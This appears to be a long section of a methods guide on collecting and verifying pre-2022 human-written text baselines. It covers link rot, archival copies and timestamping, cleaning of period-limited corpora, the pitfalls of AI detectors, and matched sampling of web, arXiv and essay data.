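Web pages have long been disappearing. In 2024 the Pew Research Center tested a sample of addresses that Common Crawl had recorded over the previous decade. It found that 38 per cent of pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later, and that 8 per cent of pages from 2023 had already gone. Whole publications disappear too, and more than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004. In Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), the journalist Karl Bode wrote that website owners had deleted the vast majority of his work over several decades.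 The Internet Archive and two journalism organisations plan to train 300 newsrooms in preservation by the end of 2027.

Link rot is probably a greater danger to baselines than AI scraping, because it destroys pages that nobody has copied. It also biases what is left, since the pages that survive on the live web tend to belong to institutions that can afford to maintain them. A researcher who collects "2015 text" from today's web will therefore miss many hobby sites, small newspapers and abandoned blogs.

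### Companies that buy old books in bulk

Print from before 2022 has become attractive to AI developers because it contains so little generated text. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (July 2026) reported that ISBNdb, which runs a book database, was advertising bulk purchases to AI developers. Its website offered between 1,000 and a million books at a time, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company described print from before language models as "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026).

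ISBNdb took the page down nine days after the report. 404 Media then reported ISBNdb's statement that the offer had been a test of market interest and that the company had never bought, scanned or sold a book. So the advertisement is evidence that somebody expected demand, but not that ISBNdb met any.

There is better evidence that other companies have. Court records show that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam* (Sataua, 2026) reports this, along with the company's statement that it doesn't acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (404 Media, August 2026) describes how the outlet's reporters hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books. The order ended up at an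 Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where employees say staff cut up and scan books all day. Amazon told City AM that it buys books through commercial channels to improve its products, but didn't say which products.

One bookseller told 404 Media that his weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds since April (Toohey, 2026, *AI companies are buying up old books*). The Dutch dealer in Sataua's report was asked to supply 3,001 titles for delivery to China, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, and took the request for spam. The company that sent it did not tell Sataua what it was for.

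Destroying second-hand books to scan them threatens the historical record when only a few copies survive. Libraries and publishers have other copies of common books, but nobody has published a count of how many rare ones the scanners have destroyed. The loss of access is more certain. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's scanning was lawful, partly because each scan replaced a paper copy and there was no evidence that the company had shared the scans. That reasoning gives companies a motive to destroy the originals and keep the files private. As a result, outside researchers may be unable to use some of the largest collections of text from before generative AI.

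Books printed before generative AI became widespread can also contain machine-generated text. In 2019 Springer Nature published a book on lithium-ion batteries that a program had compiled from research papers. The publisher labelled it as machine-generated, but someone buying books for an archive by publication date alone would still include it.

### How to keep a baseline safe

A baseline needs several independent copies. Attackers shut down much of the British Library in October 2023, and its web archive was unavailable for more than a year. The Internet Archive went offline for several days after an attack in October 2024. Three copies in one company's cloud account provide little protection, because one stolen password or unpaid bill could destroy them all. The copies are safer if different organisations hold them in different countries and at least one is kept offline.

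Archivists also have to check their copies, since a damaged file can go unnoticed for years. They usually do this with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. Archivists record the checksum of every file on the first day, keep the list separately from the files, and recalculate the codes on a schedule. If a code no longer matches, they replace the damaged file with a good copy and record what happened.

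Checking the copies often makes losing the baseline much less likely. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being lost or damaged in any year, independently of the others. If nobody checks for 20 years, each copy has a 33 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰), and the chance that all three fail is nearly 4 per cent (0.33³). If the archivist checks every year and replaces bad copies, the baseline is lost only when all three fail in the same year. The chance of that is 8 in a million in any year (0.02³), or about 1 in 6,000 over the 20 years.

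For a web page, the unfiltered copy that the specification requires is the raw file, which includes the original code with its menus, adverts and links, and the server's reply. Cleaning software tries to extract the article from the page, and later versions may select different text. If a researcher cleaned the 2019 pages with an old program and the 2026 pages with a new one, some of the apparent drift would come from the software. With the raw files, they can run the same program on both.

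The record of filtering should also cover every other processing step, listing the program used, its version and settings, and the number of texts before and after. For example, an entry might note that a filter for duplicates removed 41,200 of 600,000 articles on 3 March. If the baseline later turns out to contain too few wire-agency reports, which many newspapers print word for word, researchers can see from the entry that the filter is the likely cause. Corrections should go into a new numbered version so that researchers can still reproduce earlier results.

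### What researchers can share when they cannot share the text

Most writing from the years just before 2022 is under copyright, and permission to analyse a text often doesn't include permission to share it. Since 2014, British law has allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for non-commercial computational analysis, but they generally may not give the copy to anyone else. European Union law gives research organisations a similar right and lets them store the copies securely. In the United States, an appeals court ruled in 2014 that HathiTrust could let people search copyrighted books through a system that showed page numbers and the number of matches but none of the text.

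Word counts are the easiest data to release. HathiTrust's research centre has published the counts for every page of about 17 million volumes, including many that the public can't read. Researchers can use them to follow the frequency of "delve" over a century, but not to study what texts assert, because "The vaccine is safe" and "Is the vaccine safe?" contain the same words. Counting phrases preserves more of the meaning, but if the phrases are long enough, someone could reconstruct the original text by joining the ones that overlap. Google Books reduces this risk by leaving out any phrase that occurs fewer than 40 times in the collection.

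Short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that researchers use to compare the meanings of texts. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained a program that recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are words or pieces of words). Anyone who can't legally publish a text should be wary of publishing its embedding.

Researchers can publish a hash, which is a code like a checksum, for each text together with its address or catalogue number. A second team with its own lawful access can then obtain the texts, calculate the hashes and confirm that it has the same versions. Both teams must treat spacing and punctuation identically, because any difference changes the hash. Hashing suits whole articles but not single words, since anyone could hash a dictionary and look up the matches.

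When a study needs the full text, researchers can send their program to the archive instead of downloading the text. HathiTrust's research centre built a secure virtual computer for this. The researcher installs software while the machine is online, and the system then cuts most of its network access before making the books available. Staff review the results before releasing them. This is slow, and a reviewer may refuse to release the example sentences that would make a finding convincing. But unlike counts and hashes, it lets other people rerun an analysis on the original words.

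## Proving when a text was written and by whom

A checksum shows that a file has not changed since an archivist stored it, but not that the file's date was right or that a person wrote it. Nobody can reliably tell from a paragraph's style whether a model produced it, so a baseline depends mostly on dates, which can rule out ChatGPT as the author of a text that already existed in 2015.

### Evidence for a date, from weak to strong

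The date printed on a page is the weakest evidence of when the text was written. A website's owner can enter any date, and many sites rewrite articles without changing the date. Even an accurate date can be ambiguous, since 03/04/2019 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

File metadata, such as the time someone created or last saved a document, is slightly better because few people bother to falsify it. But the computer takes the time from its own clock, which the user can change, and copying a file often resets the date.

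A publisher's record is better still, because other people rely on it and would notice many of the mistakes. Examples are an entry in a newspaper's database, a journal's registration of an article or a line in a library catalogue. The main risk is that the record describes a different text from the one in hand, such as the first edition of a book that the publisher has since revised.

An independent capture date is stronger evidence because the archive usually has no stake in when the text was written and stores the text along with the date. The Wayback Machine includes the date in the copy's address, where 20190314 means 14 March 2019.

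The strongest evidence of a text's date is a cryptographic hash registered at the time with a trusted timestamp service or a public ledger. A forger would have to break the cryptography or corrupt the service or ledger to fake one. Hardly anyone registered hashes of ordinary writing before 2022, so most of a baseline has to depend on web captures and publishers' records.

Patent examiners have long experience with disputed dates, because nobody can patent an invention that was already public. The European Patent Office (EPO) guideline *7.5.1 Establishing the publication date* tells examiners to check first whether a date is correct, and then whether the content in question was public on that date. The second check is needed because a page from 2016 can contain a paragraph added in 2024. When the date is missing or doubtful, the EPO's *7.5 Internet disclosures* lists web archives first among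 the further evidence to consider, and adds that gaps in the Internet Archive do not make the copies it does hold less credible. For printed publications, Mondaq, a legal news service, noted in a report on an EPO appeal that lawyers sometimes have to find a library copy with a date stamp to show when a publication became available.

A capture date or library stamp gives only the latest date the text could have been written. If that date falls before a cutoff, that is enough to show the text predates it. To place the text in a particular year, a researcher also needs an earliest date, which might come from an event the text mentions or from an earlier capture of the site that lacks the page.

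### How hashing and timestamping work

The hash in a timestamp is the same kind of code as an archivist's checksum. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 code, or to find a second text with the same code. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, a 78-digit number.

A timestamp service attaches a date to the hash. Adams et al. (2001), in *RFC 3161*, specified the standard way of doing this, and the manual for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, describes the exchange:

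1. The archivist computes the hash of a file and sends it to the service, which never sees the text itself.
2. The service adds the current date and time, signs the result and sends it back as a token. Only someone with the service's private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
3. The archivist checks the signature and stores the token with the file.
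4. If somebody questions the date years later, they compute the file's hash again, compare it with the hash in the token and check the signature themselves.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the service. A dishonest operator, or anyone who stole the private key, could sign a false date.

A public ledger requires less trust because thousands of computers hold copies of it. The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity* explains how this works with Bitcoin. The ledger grows in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would alter every later hash. Adding a block also requires finding, by trial and error, a number that gives the block a hash starting with many zeros. A forger who wanted to add a false entry to a block from 2019 would have to redo this search for that block and every later one, and overtake the computers still adding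 new blocks.

Space in the ledger is expensive, at about two cents a byte when the post appeared. OpenTimestamps, a free service released in 2016, saves space by combining many hashes into one with a Merkle tree. Suppose four people submit files A, B, C and D. The service combines the hashes of A and B into one hash, does the same for C and D, and then combines the two results into a single root hash, which it puts in the ledger. To prove the date of C, its owner needs only C itself, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, from which anyone can recompute the root. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the proof. With 90,000 files, roughly the number waiting at the time of the post, a proof takes about 17 hashes.

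The proof works only if someone keeps an exact copy of the file. Hash functions can also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function. An archivist who deposits codes from two unrelated functions is protected if one of them fails.

### What a timestamp can and cannot prove

A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that a person wrote it, since a timestamping service will also sign the hash of a chatbot's answer. Even text from before generative AI may be machine-written. In the 2010s, a program called Lsjbot wrote millions of short articles for the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia, all with correct revision dates. Wikipedia labels the accounts of such programs, so researchers can exclude their articles.

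Direct evidence of authorship includes handwritten drafts, letters to an editor, and revision histories in which the text grows over several days. Very few texts in a large baseline have such evidence, so researchers have to infer human authorship of most texts from their dates. This inference is strong for text from before 2019 and slightly weaker for text from the two years when GPT-3 was on sale.

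Timestamping a text today cannot prove that it dates from 2019. If someone finds an essay marked "May 2019" on an old laptop and timestamps it in December 2026, the timestamp proves only that the essay existed in December 2026. Anyone could generate an essay that same day, type "May 2019" at the top, and get an equally valid timestamp. The timestamp is still useful, because in 2036 it will show that nobody has altered the essay since December 2026.

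In early 2024, for example, the forum post's author timestamped the hash lists of collections with about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. Anyone who holds the files can detect changes made after that date. But the timestamps were made more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot by themselves show that any of the files predates it.

To prove that a text dates from 2019, a researcher needs a record from that year. With each crawl, Common Crawl releases an index containing a hash of every page it stored. If a page's hash matches an entry in a 2019 index, and several people have kept copies of that index since then, the page existed in the same form in 2019.

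### How much a capture requirement helps

Suppose a researcher collects a million live web pages dated before November 2022. For 30,000 of them, or 3 per cent, the date is misleading because someone backdated the page or revised it later without changing the date. If 35 per cent of those 30,000 pages contain model-generated text, then 10,500 pages, or about 1 per cent of the baseline, are contaminated. These figures are only illustrative.

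Contamination of about 1 per cent would hardly affect most measurements, but it can distort counts of marker words. Suppose people use "delve" 3 times per million words, and the 1.05 per cent of pages that are contaminated use it 300 times per million. If all the pages are about the same length, the baseline frequency is 0.9895 × 3 + 0.0105 × 300, or about 6.1 per million, which is twice the true figure. If the frequency in later text is 24 per million, the researcher will report that the word has become about four times as common, when it has really become eight times as common.

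The researcher can reduce this error by requiring an archived capture of each page from before the cutoff. Suppose that 10,000 of the 30,000 misleading pages are backdated and 20,000 are revised old pages. The backdated pages did not exist before the cutoff, so no archive captured them by then. Suppose also that archives captured 60 per cent of all the other pages before the cutoff.

| Rule | Pages kept | Pages with model text | Share |
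|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the date on the page | 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 1.05% |
| Require an early capture, but use the live text | 594,000 | 4,200 | 0.71% |
| Require an early capture and use the captured text | 594,000 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from using the captured text. A researcher who only checks that a capture exists and then downloads the live page keeps the revised pages in the baseline with their new wording. The last row is zero if no page had model text before the cutoff and the archive's copies are accurate.

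About 40 per cent of the pages are rejected, and these will not be typical, because archives tend to capture large, well-linked sites more often than small ones. The researcher should therefore compare the rejected and accepted pages by genre, country and language, and correct the shares if the two groups differ.

### How later text gets into old copies

A silent edit, one the publisher does not announce, is visible when two archived captures of a page have the same printed date but different words. If only the live page is available, a mention of an event after that date can reveal the edit. Many edits leave no such clue, especially when someone used a language model only to polish the prose.

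Archived pages can also show content that is newer than their capture date. A web page consists of many files, which an archive may have stored on different days. When someone opens the archived page, the replay software loads the available version of each file that is nearest in date to the main one, which may be years later. Scripts in the page may also load material from the live web. The usual sign is a mismatch within the page, such as a 2017 article next to a list of headlines from 2024. To avoid this, researchers can extract text only from the main stored file and ignore anything that a script adds.

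Software often introduces errors when it converts scans of printed sources into text. The best accounts of these errors come from people who build period-limited language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen year. They have a strong reason to look for misdated text, because a single later book can add information from after the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. In one encyclopedia, the software had turned the year 1289 into 1989. Kocur also tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. In 11 of them, less than 1 per cent of the characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair, in some cases because the software had read across two columns and mixed their lines together. A spelling check would miss that kind of damage, since each line is fine by itself. The damage leaves word counts largely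 unchanged, but it would make any study of phrases or factual claims less reliable.

Newer text-recognition software, which relies on language models, makes fewer mistakes but more dangerous ones. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that it tends to "hallucinate modern facts" into old text. These errors are fluent and look like part of the original. A researcher who uses such software to retranscribe the scans in a baseline may add modern content that the baseline is supposed to exclude, so the original images and the older transcription are worth keeping.

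Catalogues often list the date of the original work rather than the edition, so a reprint can contain text newer than its listed date. A novel from 1890 may come with an introduction from 1990 and footnotes by a living editor. Later translations are easy to overlook for the same reason. After training, Kocur found 79 translations still in copyright among the supposedly old Polish texts, along with 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. These 90 texts made up only 0.04 per cent of the collection.

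Searching for modern words will catch many such cases, but it can also flag old texts. Kocur could not use "stalin" as a warning sign because it appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. Old texts can mention later years, as when a 1908 report on a loan gave 1968 as the year of the last repayment. After the search and other checks, Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5 per cent of the text, including 418 duplicates. One check found 13 scans of modern editions that the catalogue's date field had not flagged.

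### The cleaning of Lüshi-1840

Old Chinese books are an extreme case because the open collections give no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model on text written before 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because his surname matched the dynasty's name. The resulting collection had almost nothing from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, yet the name of a reign that started in 1875 appeared 2,633 times. When Liu gave the trained model a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model's most probable continuation began the name of the next reign, which started in 1851.

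Liu then began again with 14,934 books. The pipeline kept 5,291 texts from Buddhist and Daoist canons without dating them individually. For the other 9,643, Liu used a language model to classify whether each book was older than 1840, based on its title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters. The model only assigned labels and wrote none of the collection's text. Liu excluded 164 books as too late, 245 as modern critical editions and 825 as impossible to date. A further rule removed 50 books with too many late names or citations. The pipeline also deleted suspicious paragraphs from 797 of the remaining books and dropped 1,388 duplicates, which left 12,262 books.

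The late reign names that Liu had used as warning signs then fell to zero or to harmless coincidences. As Liu points out, this shows only that the deletion rules had run. The more informative check was a search for signs that the rules had not used, and it found plenty of late material:

- Prefaces and notes in 11 books had dates between 1841 and 1850, because the rules looked only for reigns from 1851 onwards.
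- One medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924.
- Fourteen files had notes by Japanese copyists and editors with dates between 1841 and 1928.
- At least four whole books appeared to be later than 1840.

The four books make up only 0.05 per cent of the characters, but Liu has no total for the rest. Liu also tested the finished model's knowledge and concluded that none of those tests would have revealed this material. An apparent lack of knowledge about later events is therefore poor evidence that a model's training text is clean.

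Liu cites another project with the same problem. Its developer had trained a small model on Chinese texts that were supposed to date from before 1424, and later found that 19 per cent of the documents contained editorial writing from the eighteenth century. The original works may well have been as old as their catalogue dates, but editors had added to the copies more than three hundred years later. The 19 per cent is a share of documents, so the share of words written by those editors could be much smaller.

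Anyone who cleans a baseline for 2022 can copy Liu's second check. They might remove pages that mention GPT-4, then search the remaining pages for mentions of the loss of the submersible *Titan* in June 2023. If many pages mention it, the cleaning has missed other pages written after 2022 too.

### The date filter behind TypewriterCorpus

English books usually have a publication date in the catalogue, but it can be the wrong one. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterCorpus, a collection of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of it comes from scanned books in Harvard's libraries. The team selected books by date and kept only those that scored above 92 for scanned-text quality. They then removed traces of later handling, including library ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and web addresses.

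Some text from after 1913 still got through the filter. The finished model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues found that the catalogue may date a journal or other series by the year it began, so volumes from long after 1913 had passed the filter. They traced the answer about Czechoslovakia to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882, and the one about the Civil Rights Act to the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

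The same mistake is easy to make with web pages. A blog that started in 2011 may have posts from last week, and most of the text in a Wikipedia article created in 2006 may have been added since 2023. A researcher has to date the particular volume, post or revision.

Levine's team had similar trouble with talkie, a larger model of pre-1931 English. They filtered its training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the model still knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even so, later text was easier for all these builders to spot than it is for someone compiling a 2022 baseline. A book from 1964 differs from one from 1910 in its vocabulary and the events it mentions, whereas a page that somebody rewrote with a model in 2024 may describe the same facts as before in slightly smoother prose. For recent text, good date evidence is therefore more useful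 than any search for anachronisms.

### Why an AI detector should not clean a baseline

Filtering the whole collection with an AI detector, a program that estimates from the style of a text whether a model wrote it, will remove mostly human writing if few pages are contaminated. In the example above, 10,500 pages out of a million contained model text. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would remove 9,450 contaminated pages and 19,790 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the deleted pages would be clean.

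The detector is also more likely to wrongly flag plain, predictable or formulaic prose, and researchers have measured especially high error rates for some second-language writers. Deleting those texts would distort the baseline, much as the obscenity filter distorted C4 by removing so much African American English.

The detector also biases a study of drift, because it removes the human writing that most resembles a model's. The baseline then looks less like model text than people's writing really was, so later text will seem to have moved further towards the models than it has. Suppose "delve" occurs 3 times per million words in human text, and the deleted pages contained a fifth of those occurrences. The baseline frequency falls to about 2.4 per million. If later text has 24 per million, the word will seem to have become ten times as common instead of eight.

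A detector can still help if researchers don't use it to delete pages from the corpus. They can use its scores to decide which pages' date evidence to check more closely, or record the scores as labels and repeat the analysis without the flagged pages. If the result changes, they should find out why before choosing between the two versions.

### Scoring origin with uncertainty

A small public dataset released in August 2026 scores texts using only evidence of their date, not their style. It contains the titles and abstracts of 5,034 arXiv papers. For each paper, it gives a date by which the text existed, an estimated probability that the text is of human origin, and a 90 per cent credible interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the underlying assumptions are right. For example, an abstract from June 2017 has a probability of 0.995 and an interval from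 0.85 to 0.997.

The interval is so wide because arXiv is the only source of evidence for the date. The dataset counts a hundred captures by one archive as one source, since a single fault or fraud could affect them all. It classes 2,500 of the abstracts as safely early, meaning they date from before 2021 and the lower end of the interval is at least 0.8. None would qualify if the threshold were 0.9.

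Unlike a detector, this approach cannot penalise a writer for plain prose, and it marks a text with too little evidence as unknown instead of calling it generated. But abstracts with the same date have the same probability score to six decimal places, whatever their subject, so the score is little more than the date combined with an assumption about how common machine text was at the time (about 0.4 per cent for 2017). The dataset's maker also did not adjust the scores against real outcomes, so there is no evidence that texts with a score of 0.99 are human 99 per cent of the time.

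The dates need checking too. The documentation describes them as dates of first submission, but many papers whose arXiv numbers place them in 2017 or 2018 have a date in the last days of February 2019. These are probably the dates when arXiv last updated the records. A later date is safer for showing that an abstract predates generative AI, because authors can rewrite an abstract when they revise a paper, but it would put a 2017 text in the wrong year of a time series. arXiv keeps a separate date for every version of a paper, so a researcher can look up the right one. Storing those dates and the names of the independent witnesses would be better than storing a single probability, because other researchers could then apply their own assumptions.

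## Drawing comparable samples of old and new text

Even if every date is right, a sample from 2019 and a sample from 2026 can differ for reasons unrelated to language models. The later authors may be younger, or more of them may have learned English as a second language. They may write about other subjects or at greater length, and whoever collected the samples may have used different software. To find out whether writing itself has changed, a researcher first has to make the two samples alike in these respects, which is called matching.

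### How to match two samples

The first steps concern how the researcher collects the text:

1. Take both samples from the same source, such as one newspaper or one section of an archive, and check whether its rules for accepting text have changed.
2. Keep the same genres and languages in the same proportions.
3. Run the same extraction software, with the same settings, on the raw files of both samples.
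4. Set the same minimum and maximum length, and measure passages of equal length.

The third step is necessary because the same words can give different results in different formats. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave AI detectors identical texts by GPT-4o, once as plain text and once inside the code of a web page. A detector called Binoculars flagged all the plain texts but only 88.6 per cent of the embedded ones. Changes in web design can also distort a comparison. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* that many newer pages load their text through a script, so the main file in an archive may contain almost none of it.

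A text's length affects many measures of its style. The type-token ratio, for example, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. A researcher can avoid this by measuring only the first 100 words of each text.

Discarding texts outside a narrow range of lengths is riskier. If people write longer texts when they use a model, the later texts that are still short will come mostly from people who don't use one, and the comparison will miss much of the change. Matching on any other feature that models may have altered carries the same risk.

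After these steps, the researcher can match by topic, author or task. Matching by topic, such as pairing each later article on flood insurance with an earlier one, reduces differences caused by changes in the news. Matching by author follows the same people over time, which rules out a change in who is writing, but it leaves out newcomers, and the authors are older and more experienced in the later sample. Matching by task compares answers to the same question, which holds the subject and purpose nearly constant even if different people answer.

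Following the same authors over time shows whether their writing has changed. A study of what readers now come across should also include new authors, since they are part of the change.

### The same essay questions before and after ChatGPT

A free online course on the ethics of AI, run by the University of Helsinki and its partners, used the same essay questions before and after ChatGPT's release. Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, analysed 56,878 English essays that 3,582 participants submitted between November 2020 and October 2024. They compared the 21,869 essays from before the release with the 22,227 submitted at least a year after it.

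The average essay grew from 150.5 to 230.1 words and punctuation marks, with a sharp jump around March 2023. Students went from writing 6.9 sentences per essay to 9.8, but the sentences were hardly any longer. The type-token ratio fell from 0.617 to 0.577. Leppänen and colleagues interpret this as less varied vocabulary, but they calculated the ratio on whole essays, so the extra length could explain much or all of the decline.

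The changes in word frequency are harder to explain by essay length, because the frequencies are relative to the size of each essay. "Delve" rose about tenfold, from 2.8 to 29 per million. But the early essays contain only about 3.3 million words and punctuation marks, so "delve" occurred roughly nine times in them, and the exact multiple is uncertain. The evidence from "foster" is firmer because the word occurred about 180 times in the early essays. It rose almost elevenfold, from 56 to 603 per million.

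Even when the question stays the same, students may write about different subjects as the news changes. "Generative AI" became about 54 times as common, and "deep fake" fell to about a quarter of its earlier frequency. "Transparency" and "accountability" rose three- or fourfold, but Leppänen and colleagues could not tell whether students had become more interested in these issues or language models were introducing them. They also ran topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, on answers to the two questions that gave students the most freedom, and found no meaningful change in broad topics. A change of subject can't easily explain why "recommendation system" became four times as common while "recommender system" fell to 15% of its earlier level, because both terms mean the same thing.

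The main weakness is that the team had no information on the students' ages, countries or first languages, so the later group may have been a different mix of people. The significance tests also produce p-values that are too small, because they treat the essays as independent even though each participant wrote about 16 on average. Even so, a gradual change in enrolment is unlikely to have lengthened the essays so abruptly in early 2023. Many students probably began using ChatGPT or something similar. Some may have written in another language and had a model translate, but Leppänen and colleagues think the added length points to models writing whole answers.

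### Who is submitting to arXiv

arXiv's dated and labelled records make it easier to match old and new samples, but the set of papers submitted there has changed quickly. Monthly submissions doubled in about eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

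The growth was uneven. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who criticised arXiv's response on her blog, notes that submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those last two years. Since total submissions only doubled, that category's share must have roughly tripled. A word that is common in AI research would therefore become more frequent across arXiv even if word use within each field stayed the same.

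The number of submissions per author has also risen, which gives the most productive people more influence over any average. Suppose 100 authors each post one paper a year, and then ten of them start posting ten each. Those ten now supply 100 of the 190 papers. If they have always written shorter sentences than the others, the average sentence on arXiv will get shorter even though nobody has changed their style. Sampling one paper per author per year would prevent this.

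arXiv's new rules change the mix further. Since 1 October 2026 it has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month, a limit that Boboris describes as a "stopgap". Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may nevertheless affect which papers people send, because someone with five finished papers now has to choose two. In computer science, moderators now also expect review and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere, as The Decoder reported. Reviews summarise other people's work and use different language from reports of new results, so losing some of them could look like a change in style.

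A researcher could make the comparison fairer by staying within one category, leaving out review and position papers in every year, and taking one paper per author. They could then repeat it with only authors who had also posted before 2022. In any series that runs past September 2026, they should mark the cap as a possible break.

### Sampling new websites from the Wayback Machine

The open web is harder to sample because it has no central point of submission and no complete list of pages. Garg and colleagues developed a method using the index of the Wayback Machine, which had about 1.75 trillion entries, one for each stored copy of a page or other file. They started with a smaller index containing every 6,000th entry and removed images, scripts and other files that people do not read as pages. They then looked up when the archive had first captured each remaining page and used that date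 as an estimate of when the page was created.

This method favours pages that the archive copies often. A page with 60 copies has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the smaller index, while one with more than 6,000 is certain to appear. A few popular domains made up nearly half of the index, and Garg and colleagues reduced those domains' share. Their final collection has 27.3 million addresses first archived between 1996 and 2021. They warn that a perfectly representative sample of the web is not feasible, so researchers should decide which biases to reduce and say which remain.

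Dolezal and colleagues adapted the method to estimate how much new web text comes from models. They drew monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, as follows:

1. They took pages that the Wayback Machine had first captured in the month in question, aiming for 10,000 a month.
2. They allowed only one page per site and left out pages with long, complicated addresses.
3. They downloaded the oldest copy of each page, which avoids later edits.
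4. They extracted the main text with a program called Trafilatura and kept the longest paragraph, dropping the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.
5. They kept only English text and ran it through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that sorts text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written.

The share of sites classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35 per cent by mid-2025. The team then used the same samples to test whether web text had become more uniform, less accurate or more cheerful.

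Because the design takes one page from each site, the 35 per cent does not describe all new pages or what people read. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day counts the same as an abandoned blog with one post. The limit keeps big sites from filling the sample, but rarely archived sites are still less likely to be included. The 100-word minimum leaves out most short posts and comments.

The dating can also be wrong, because a page can be much older than its first capture. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) looked up a million addresses of online images and found captures for only 22.7 per cent. If the archive first captured a 2015 page in 2024, Dolezal's method would count it as new. Such errors add human text to the later samples and make the estimate too low.

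The team chose Pangram after testing four detectors, and it made no errors on texts of more than 50 words. But each length band had only 20 human texts, so the true rate of false alarms in a band could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Pangram flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT, which is better evidence that false alarms are rare. The low count is less reliable as evidence that the web had no generated text then, because Pangram failed to detect the output of the two oldest models in the tests, which work like GPT-3.

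### Sampling the whole web from Common Crawl

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl collections made between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. They used the plain-text version of each page that Common Crawl supplies, so the extraction method was the same throughout.

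They ran the text through an open model from Pangram that scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. They chose that threshold to bring the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages reached it. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35 per cent did.

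As a check, the team also ran 62,370 of the pages through the commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 per cent of them. High agreement is expected, because most pages are human-written and any two detectors that rarely flag anything will usually agree. If each flagged 5 per cent of pages at random, they would agree on 90.5 per cent (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The detectors flag similar numbers of pages but often disagree about which ones.

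### Why 10 per cent and 35 per cent are both right

The two figures describe different sets of pages. Common Crawl collects what is online at the time of the crawl, including recipes from 2014 and company histories from 2008, and these older pages lower the overall share.

Suppose that 2,650 of the 10,000 pages date from after ChatGPT's release and the other 7,350 are older. If the detector flags 35 per cent of the newer pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the older ones, it flags about 928 newer pages and 74 older ones. The total is about 1,000, or 10 per cent of the sample.

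The 2,650 is only the number needed to reconcile the two figures, because nobody knows the true age of most pages. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the pages in each sample had a publication date in their code, so the 35 per cent comes from at most about 1,500 pages and has a margin of error of at least 2.4 percentage points. A more serious problem is that dated pages are not typical. News stories and blog posts usually have dates, while product listings and contact pages often don't. If models write more blog posts than contact pages, 35 per cent is too high for new pages in general.

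Researchers can date some undated pages by the "Last-Modified" time that some web servers send with a page. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, added these times to Common Crawl's index, which lets a researcher study pages of different ages within a single crawl. But many servers don't send the time, and a small correction to an old page can reset it.

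Old pages in a new crawl are a poor substitute for an old crawl because of link rot. The Pew team avoided this by taking its early samples from crawls made in 2021 and 2022.

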